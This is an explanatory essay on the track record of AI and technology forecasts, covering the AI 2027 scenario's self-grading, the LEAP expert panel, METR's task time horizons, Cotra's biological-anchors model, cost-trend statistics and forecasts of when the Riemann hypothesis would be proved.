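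The scenario's worst category was how much AI speeds up AI research, which scored only 17 percent. After the scenario came out, a randomised trial found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, and the forecasters decided that they had set their starting point too high. One of them wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was most of the reason for the low score. The score therefore mostly reflects a mistake about the past rather than how quickly AI improved afterwards.

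The authors graded themselves again in August 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put actual progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. This doesn't show that progress sped up, because they had dropped the old benchmark predictions and some of those about computing power. Their largest error was overestimating public concern about AI, as the AI Digest crowd had. The scenario had also predicted that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this.

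These forecasters graded themselves fairly harshly, especially compared with how Kurzweil graded himself. It would still help to compare their predictions with equally detailed ones from people who expected slow progress.

### A panel with all three groups

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, comes closest to the fair test that the older records lacked. Since the summer of 2025, the institute has asked specialists, superforecasters and the public the same questions at the same time. It plans to run the panel for three years, with a new survey each month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the surveys cover AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, including questions on benchmarks, hiring and the Millennium Prize Problems.

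Besides the experts, there are 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population, but many of these people were especially engaged in its earlier research, so they have probably had more practice at forecasting than most people.

The wording of one of the first questions also caused trouble. It asked panellists to predict what other panellists would conclude, rather than to say what they believed themselves. After readers objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had described the answers, the institute corrected the description.

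In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

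That 33 percent should be treated with caution because GPT-5.2 scored it on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, and the benchmark's organisers keep changing the problems. Later sets may be harder. Harder sets won't make the forecast right, though, because the question is about the best score, and the institute says it will resolve at 33 percent or higher.

A reader pointed out that the set was also small, with only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and each of the previous leading models solved one. Each problem is therefore worth almost seven percentage points, and a model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The experts' forecasts were very probably too low, but we can't tell precisely by how much from this result.

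Specialists and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions in that survey. Where they differed, the specialists usually expected more progress. For example, they expected large data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 and the public expected 83, though the difference between specialists and superforecasters was not statistically significant.

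The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by spring 2026 the superforecasters had caught up with the experts. Their median date for general AI was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Over the previous nine months, the superforecasters' most common rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 had risen from that of a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, to that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The experts had moved about half as far on this scale, and the public had hardly moved.

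So the superforecasters' scepticism of 2022 didn't last. We don't yet know whether their newer forecasts are more accurate than the specialists', because most of the panel's questions haven't resolved.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Scores on a benchmark cannot rise above 100 percent, so the trend in any one benchmark is short. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, devised a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. It rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

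METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each system, METR fits the curve

Chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the system's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2. A system with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

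The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI system works on them. The chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every task at the horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which makes them much tidier than most real work.

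Time horizons have grown exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 each year. Estimates that focus on recent models give a doubling time closer to four months, which multiplies it by about eight each year.

This trend holds up well when other people reanalyse the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons were less certain. For example, counting failed human attempts made them 28 to 47 percent longer.

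The doublings aren't all equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as difficult for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They didn't dispute the exponential growth.

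In the spring of 2026, LEAP panellists forecast the longest horizon any system would reach by the end of the year, using a stricter version of the measure that requires success 80 percent of the time. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

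To rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, so the experts had in effect forecast growth at the old long-run rate. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours.

Even people who follow the field closely sometimes underestimated its pace. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) writes that one of the forecasts she made in mid-January, for the 50 percent time horizon, was clearly too low by early March.

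### A curve that should have flattened

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that time horizons might be about to level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, which had already passed when the paper came out.

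Ge and colleagues' curve fitted better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But they measured errors in absolute time, whereas METR fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When absolute errors are squared, missing a two-hour horizon by ten minutes counts a hundred times as much as missing a two-minute horizon by one minute, so the fit depends heavily on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair.

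They also proposed a more interesting model, in which AI's ability is the product of two technologies:

Horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from training a large language model, and reasoning ability comes from the extra training that began with o1. Each follows its own S-shaped curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The curves' estimated midpoints were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

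Multiplying S-shaped curves can produce something that looks exponential for a long time. Well before its midpoint, each curve grows roughly like eˣ, so k of them multiplied together grow like eᵏˣ. As each curve levels off, it stops adding to the growth, but the product keeps rising until the last one levels off. On this view, METR's straight line comes from successive inventions, and it will bend if researchers don't come up with another. Ge and colleagues said their data couldn't show whether researchers would do so.

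The simple curve failed almost immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day as the preprint, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*. METR added results for two such models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 February. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above the earlier exponential trend, but the measurement was very noisy, with a METR range of 5 to 66 hours according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

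Even a maximum of 5 hours was probably too high for the curve. An S-shaped curve of this type reaches half its maximum at its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passed close to that value, its maximum was less than about four and a half hours. This comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

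Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the forecast first among wrongly predicted S-curves, ahead of years of official forecasts that solar power was about to level off. That judgement is fair for the simple curve, but those first results couldn't show whether the two-part model was right, because its projection stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and flattened only after that.

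By May, METR was having trouble measuring the best models. The early version of Mythos had a 50 percent horizon of more than 16 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). METR added much longer tasks for its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

That update came out in November, four months after growth should have started to fade under the two-part model. Growth was still exponential on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. For instance, METR's staff asked them to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. The plateau hadn't appeared in the kind of task that Ge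 and colleagues analysed, but the update gives no reason to assume that the same trend applies to all work.

METR had already explained that it doesn't fit S-shaped curves because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different maximum heights. Ge and colleagues largely agreed that data alone couldn't show which curve was right. They called both their alternative model and continued exponential growth plausible. The version of their paper for the 2026 ICML conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

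### Knowledge, optimism or a short horizon

The short one-year horizon can't fully explain why the AI Digest crowd did so well on benchmarks. The 2021 forecasters were also looking one year ahead when they missed badly on MATH, and the LEAP experts' forecast for 2026 was too low before the year had properly begun. The annual State of AI Report, by an investor, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Those predictions cover business and politics as well as technology, and may have been chosen to be bold, but they still show that a one-year deadline doesn't guarantee success.

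Optimism probably helped, since few cautious people would have predicted that the best FrontierMath score would rise from 2 percent to 40 percent in a year. But optimism alone would have made all the forecasts too high if progress was moderate, or all roughly right if it was fast. Instead, the crowd's forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and public concern and too low for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. Its more optimistic members were no more accurate than the rest, and the even more optimistic *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred.

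There is better evidence that up-to-date knowledge helps. Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 overall, but 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3 was announced part-way through the survey. Knowing about that one model seems to have improved people's ranks a lot. Several people near the top also follow AI professionally, including Cotra and two of Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who came 10th and 16th. But we only know the ranks of people who agreed to be named, so this could make insiders look better at forecasting than they are.

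Nobody put the same questions to superforecasters, senior researchers or the public, so the survey can't show whether enthusiasts forecast better than those groups would have. It also covers only one year, in which reasoning models improved quickly and no newer method replaced them. A second survey by the same organisers closed on 25 January 2026, and its questions resolve at the end of 2026.

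## A forecast that got computing power right and algorithms wrong

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, started from the human brain to forecast human-level AI, because a forecast decades ahead can't start from current benchmark scores the way a forecast of next year's scores can. Cotra's model gave a median date of about 2050. The model breaks the forecast into separate quantities, so we can see which ones Cotra got right and which one caused most of the error.

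### From the brain to a date

Cotra asked when an AI developer could first afford the computation needed to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would take. Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and estimated how much computation had gone into producing one. The answer depends on what you count, so Cotra used six estimates and called them "biological anchors". A guide by Epoch AI gives their medians and the weight Cotra put on each.

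| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-like network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-like network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
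| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-like network, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent went to the possibility that all six were much too low.

The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. You need only the sentence to judge a true-or-false answer about it, but you might need years to judge how well a model runs a company. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the forecasting model. The evolution anchor looks stranger, since Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the processing power of a nematode worm.

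The other half of the model forecasts how much computation developers can afford:

Effective computation = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a new method can train an equally good model with half the computation. Cotra assumed that from 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Cotra also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it was a million times lower, and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years.

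The forecast date is when the affordable amount of computing power reaches the required amount. The model gave a 10 percent chance of this by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 so it wouldn't look too precise, and in 2022 moved it to 2040.

### Five years of compounding

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecasts with events, using a report card that John Crox wrote in 2025. Crox graded a 2023 version of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, but most of the criticisms also apply to Cotra's version. The actual growth rates came from Epoch AI.

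Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation. Their big mistake was underestimating growth in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to be about 30 percent a year and was actually about 200 percent. They also didn't account for developers training models for longer, but that was a smaller mistake.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had more trouble with these quantities. Hadshar compared their forecasts with Cotra's and found that some of theirs were already inaccurate by 2023, even though they were newer and covered a shorter period. Cotra's model gives about a 46 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050 with Cotra's own figures for hardware, spending and algorithms, but a 35 percent chance by 2070 with the superforecasters' figures.

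Growth of 200 percent a year means tripling every year. After five years, algorithms would be 1.3⁵ = 3.7 times as efficient at 30 percent annual growth and 3⁵ = 243 times as efficient at 200 percent, a difference of about 65 times. At 30 percent a year, a 243-fold gain would take about 21 years.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress has a large effect on the forecast date. At Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, effective computation grows about 2.4-fold a year, so a millionfold increase takes about 16 years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the other rates stay the same, it takes 8 years. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

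### An easy task from 2012

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from a single 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation later neural networks needed to match the performance of AlexNet, whose success at recognising photographs in 2012 helped start the deep learning era. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

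Cotra assumed slower progress than that, for reasons that seemed sensible. Recognising photographs is a narrow task with a clear score, and large groups of researchers had worked directly on improving it. Researchers could not do the same for a transformative model because none existed yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

Some people thought the adjustment went the wrong way. A reader who commented on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* in 2022 had heard that efficiency was now doubling every year. These assumptions give very different results after five years:

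| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain after five years |
|---|---|
| 30 percent a year, as Cotra assumed | 3.7 times |
| Doubling every 16 months, as in the AlexNet study | 13 times |
| Doubling every year, as the reader had heard | 32 times |
| Tripling every year, the later estimate | 243 times |

Cotra's adjustment made the error worse, but the study's own rate would still have been much too low. Alexander blames the choice of task. By 2019 it was easy to match AlexNet, and researchers had already found most of the big efficiency gains on that task. Much more remained to be found on tasks at the limit of what AI could do. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The 200 percent figure also depends on the tasks chosen, so it is less solid than it sounds.

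Cotra had warned that, of her model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in how to adjust the figure. But in a passage that Hadshar quotes, she also calls her hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she hadn't read the semiconductor industry's own reports or interviewed any hardware experts. The hardware forecasts turned out fine, but a reader in 2020 couldn't have known from her warnings which forecast would be wrong.

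### How much hangs on one guess

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two numbers. The complaint was mainly about Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount the model says they need, however strange the reasoning behind that amount. Nostalgebraist mentioned only briefly that the algorithm forecast rested on one paper about image recognition. Alexander thinks the main complaint was wrong, because the problem turned out to be the number behind the algorithm forecast rather than Moore's law.

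Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had a related objection. Cotra gave a range of values for the computation a transformative model would need but single values for inputs such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which made the final forecast too confident. A range from 30 to 200 percent would have allowed for both the 16-year wait and the 8-year wait in the example above. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn changed several inputs and found that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period.

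The anchors that attracted the most ridicule, such as the one involving nematodes, had little effect on the date. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Because growth is exponential, a tenfold error in the computation required moves the date by only about two and a half years at Cotra's rates, whereas an error in the growth rate gets bigger every year.

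*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disputes this kinder view of the anchors. It argues that estimating the computation needed for human-level AI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. An error of a factor of a million would move the date by about 16 years. But nobody can settle whether Cotra's estimate was seriously wrong until someone builds such a system and other people agree that it counts. The five years of data test only the supply half of the model, and Crox's corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast.

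Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole calculation because he expected a new method to make it irrelevant before 2050, since so many people would be looking for one. Alexander thinks no such method had appeared by February 2026. Reasoning models were a real change in 2024, but he thinks they were too small a change to explain the error in Cotra's forecast. If he's right, the forecast was wrong even though Cotra correctly expected the method to stay the same. That counts against the claim that forecasts are good as long as the method doesn't change.

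### Why costs are often predictable

Cotra's success in forecasting hardware prices is not unusual. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, correctly predicted steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The costs of many other technologies have also fallen at fairly steady rates, probably because each cost reflects many small improvements in materials, machines and factories. In any given year some of these improvements fall short, but rarely all of them at once.

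Production offers another explanation. Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

Cost = a × x^(−b)

Here x is the total made so far, a is a constant, and b measures how quickly makers learn. If x grows exponentially, as e^(gt), the cost becomes a × e^(−bgt). The cost then falls exponentially over time, so it's hard to tell whether experience or the passage of time caused the drop. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). The forecasts based on production were only slightly better, and the two usually erred in the same direction.

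How far should anyone trust such a trend? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out an answer. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, their basic model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed drift μ, which is negative when costs fall, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The shocks are permanent, so the technology does not return to its old trend line after a bad year.

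To forecast τ years ahead, take the average yearly change over the past m years and continue it. Two things can go wrong:

- New shocks arrive. Each adds K² to the variance, so τ years of them add τK².
- The estimated drift is slightly off. Its variance is K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, which adds τ²K²/m.

Together these give

Expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

When the record is short, the estimate of K is unreliable too, and the whole expression needs multiplying by (m − 1)/(m − 3).

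For a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket equals 30 with five years of past changes and about 13 with 33 years. More history lowers it a lot, but not below 10, because future shocks can't be predicted from past changes.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. They made more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each starting from a point in the past and using only the six years of data before it. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, seemingly because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They added a correction for this and set its size to match the errors they had seen.

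Solar panels, for example, cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, the drift had been −0.10 and the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.15.

- Seventeen years of drift takes the logarithm down by 1.7, so the central forecast for 2030 is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt.
- The basic formula gives a standard error of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) = 0.76. The correction raises this to about 1.03.
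- For panels to be as expensive in 2030 as in 2013, the price would have to end up 1.7/1.03 = 1.65 standard errors above the forecast. The chance of that is about 5 percent.

The forecast is informative but far from precise. A range of two standard errors either side runs from about 2 cents to $1.18.

Some technologies are much easier to forecast than others. Putting a few of Farmer and Lafond's estimates into the basic formula gives these results for ten years ahead:

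| Technology | Years of data | Expected fall in cost | Typical error, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk in the United States | 79 | 1.2-fold | 1.07-fold |
| Solar panels | 34 | 2.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Transistors | 38 | About 150-fold | 2.4-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | About 4,400-fold | About 35-fold |

Across the whole set, costs that fell faster also fell less steadily. Transistor costs fell unusually steadily for something that improved so quickly. DNA sequencing had a short record and huge shocks, so its trend shows the direction of future costs but gives little idea of how much they will change.

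The results make trend forecasting look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that hadn't clearly become cheaper, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Someone choosing technologies in 1960 wouldn't have known to leave it out. Experts did no better on nuclear power, and for several decades they underestimated its US cost by a factor of about three.

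### Experts against the trend line

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts with forecasts from these simple models in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. For six energy technologies, they took cost forecasts for 2019 from earlier interviews and surveys of experts, and used the models to forecast the same costs using only data available at various past dates. Some models extended the cost trend over time, and others predicted costs from production.

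The models predicted costs better than the experts did. Their ranges, meant to contain the true cost nine times out of ten, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges. Their central forecasts were also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models', so they may again be too narrow.

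But both methods underestimated how fast costs would fall for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policy and changes in the market had sped up the whole energy sector. Extending a trend line can't predict such changes, and apparently the experts couldn't either. Six related technologies over at most ten years are also a small sample, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models usually beat experts.

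Specialists may be more useful when asked about what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. A statistical model then turns the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. When other researchers tried this on solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped actual costs 83 to 100 percent of the time. The method could help with new technologies, which have little history to extrapolate.

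The cost of green hydrogen is hard to predict, and both groups in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated it. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, the machines that make green hydrogen, and finds that several reasonable cost models give quite different projections even when they assume the same rate of learning. Modellers have to decide, for example, whether experience gained in one country's factories lowers costs in another's.

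### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Cost studies leave out most of what people want to know about future technology, such as whether a particular invention will exist. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright used a panel to judge which of them had come true.

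Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, while no other field reached half. Kahn and Wiener expected pocket telephones, but also artificial moons to light large areas at night. Albright credited the successes to long-running trends in components, which kept getting cheaper and more capable. If you can count on computation becoming thousands of times cheaper, you can make a decent guess at what people will do with it, even if you don't know how the machines will work. This is only one list by two people, though, and some entries were vague enough for judges to disagree about them.

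### Hardware also needed ideas

Cotra's forecast was right about hardware and wrong about algorithms. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight does not neatly explain this, because the history does not show hardware advancing only by effort and algorithms only by ideas.

Better chips required many new ideas. Engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, put many transistors on one piece of silicon, and later learned to print them with extreme ultraviolet light. Nobody in 1965 could have listed all these steps. Cotra pointed out that the older, faster trend in hardware prices had lasted through more than one change of hardware paradigm. Farmer and Lafond's data also include technologies whose trends changed abruptly. These breaks made forecasts worse, but they weren't large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

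Algorithms can improve very steadily. Mixed integer programming is a class of planning and scheduling problems. On fixed hardware, the time the best commercial software took to solve a standard set of these problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Paul Christiano thought the results of Katja Grace's 2013 study of six areas of computing were consistent with the computation needed for a fixed task halving every 13 to 36 months. All of that progress came from new ideas, but there were enough of them for the total to follow a trend.

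The quality of the records better explains Cotra's mixed results. Computation per dollar means much the same thing from one decade to the next, and there were decades of data on it. For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on six neural networks over seven years, all measured on one old task. Farmer and Lafond's formula shows why a short record makes a forecast uncertain, but it wouldn't have revealed this mistake, because it measures how far a technology may deviate from its own trend, and Cotra was extending a trend from a different task. The 2022 tournament had the same problem. Its question about algorithmic progress was also about matching AlexNet, so even a perfect answer would have given little information about the latest language models.

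Even a good record of efficiency shows only how quickly people get better at something they can already do. Cotra treated these steady gains separately from breakthroughs, which she described as taking a training problem from impossible, or astronomically difficult, to broadly feasible. Before such a breakthrough, nobody can do the task at any price, so there is no falling cost to plot.

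## Predicting when a famous mathematical problem will be solved

Famous open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether anyone can predict a breakthrough, because mathematicians have stated the problems exactly and usually agree on whether someone has solved them. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution is very hard to date. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the hypothesis.

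### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala thought people were quite good at predicting grind. Project managers can usually estimate how long a project will take, as long as they aren't working on it themselves. Even video games, which involve a lot of creative work, often come out late but rarely absurdly late. Moore's law was their extreme example of predictable grind, because the efforts of engineers all over the world average out into steady growth.

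Suppose a project has 100 independent steps, and each takes a month on average, give or take a month. The total is about 100 months, with a typical error of only √100 = 10 months, because slow steps partly cancel out quick ones. Now suppose the project instead needs a single idea, which has a 1% chance of turning up each month. The average wait is still 100 months, but the typical error is also about 100 months, so even a forecaster who knew the average exactly couldn't give a useful date.

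Mathematicians seldom predict when a major problem will be solved, and Armstrong and Sotala think this is because mathematicians know how hard insight is to predict. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for so long that a proof seemed unlikely to come soon, but any forecast would need much wider margins than a forecast of work that needed only sustained effort. Human-level AI seemed even harder to predict because nobody could list the ideas it still needed, whereas the Riemann hypothesis lacked only a proof.

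Predictions would have smaller errors if any one of several ideas were enough to solve the problem. In the example above, five such ideas would cut the average wait from 100 months to 20. But the typical error would also be 20 months, so it would still be as large as the average wait.

### What a problem's age tells a forecaster

A forecaster who knows only a problem's age can still use the age-based rule, or Lindy's law. The rule follows from assuming that the forecaster has come across the problem at a random point in the time it stays unsolved.

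- Call the problem's whole life L years, and its present age a. The fraction of its life that has passed is f = a/L, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
- The problem will stay open for at least another x years if L is greater than a + x.
- That is the same as f being less than a/(a + x), and the chance of that is simply a/(a + x).

So

Chance of a solution within x years = 1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x)

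Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, so it was 153 years old in 2012. Under the rule, its chance of staying open for another 14 years was 153/167, or 92 percent, which left about an 8 percent chance of a solution by 2026. The chance of a solution wouldn't reach 50 percent until 2165.

The other example in the 2012 paper was P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The problem dates from 1971, so the rule gave it a 14/55, or 25 percent, chance of being solved by 2026, three times the chance it gave the Riemann hypothesis. P versus NP is still open. Two problems can't refute the rule, but they show how little it accounts for a problem's difficulty.

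The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. Metaculus' 2021 essay *Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 because they were still open. The years they went unsolved before 2000 are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, since any problem solved by then couldn't be on the list.

The essay avoids this problem by counting only the years since 2000. It uses Laplace's rule, which estimates the yearly chance of a solution as (solutions + 1)/(years + 2). Seven problems over 21 years make 147 problem-years with one solution, so the chance is 2/149, or 1.34 percent a year for each problem. A second estimate uses effort instead of years. If work on the Riemann hypothesis had grown by 2 percent a year since 1859, the total would equal about 50 years of work at the 2021 level. The essay takes 50 years as the average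 wait for a solution.

AI Impacts has also looked at how long notable conjectures stay open, and found a half-life of about 117 years. Here is what each method implies:

| Method | Even chance of a solution after | Chance within 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Age-based rule, as seen from 2012 | 153 years | 8% |
| AI Impacts' half-life for conjectures | 117 years | 8% |
| Record of the Millennium problems, 2000 to 2021 | 52 years | 17% |
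| Past effort on the Riemann hypothesis | 35 years | 24% |

None of these estimates made a proof by 2026 likely, but events with a chance of 8 to 24 percent are common, so the proof is only weak evidence against any of them. The estimate based on effort gave the proof the highest probability, and it is the only one that a forecaster could have adjusted after learning that AI was about to do much more of the work.

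William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, polled theorists about P versus NP in 2002, 2012 and 2019. Each time, a majority expected someone to settle it before 2100, though individual answers ranged from the next few years to never. The age-based rule, applied in 2012, gives an even chance of a solution by 2053. The majority's forecast is compatible with that, and the polls don't suggest that theorists could predict the date much better than the rule does.

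### A proof in 17 million lines

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that closely estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error in this formula is as small as possible. Riemann stated it in terms of where a certain function equals zero. In another equivalent version, among numbers not divisible by any square larger than 1, those with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number are mixed about as evenly as heads and tails in a long run of coin tosses.

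On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. He released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, rather than in an ordinary paper. The proof was 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people had ever written by hand, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

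By Alpöge's timeline, the work took about six weeks, starting on 6 October from an argument OpenAI had just released. Alpöge noticed that the argument resembled a method the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and looked for a way to make the method work for ordinary whole numbers. He found the right analogy, and Claude then went well beyond what he could follow.

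The Metaculus essay predicted that a proof would need a new kind of approach rather than a clever use of existing methods. It's too early to tell which this was, because nobody has yet explained the ideas in a way that other mathematicians can understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and warned that reaching human understanding would be arduous.

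The Riemann hypothesis and at least one other Millennium problem were solved that autumn. The table draws mainly on 陳 (2026), *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*, a status report from Taiwan.

| Problem | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Grigori Perelman proved it in papers from 2002 and 2003, and declined the prize in 2010 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Proved in November 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | Settled as the Clay institute worded it, in September 2026 |
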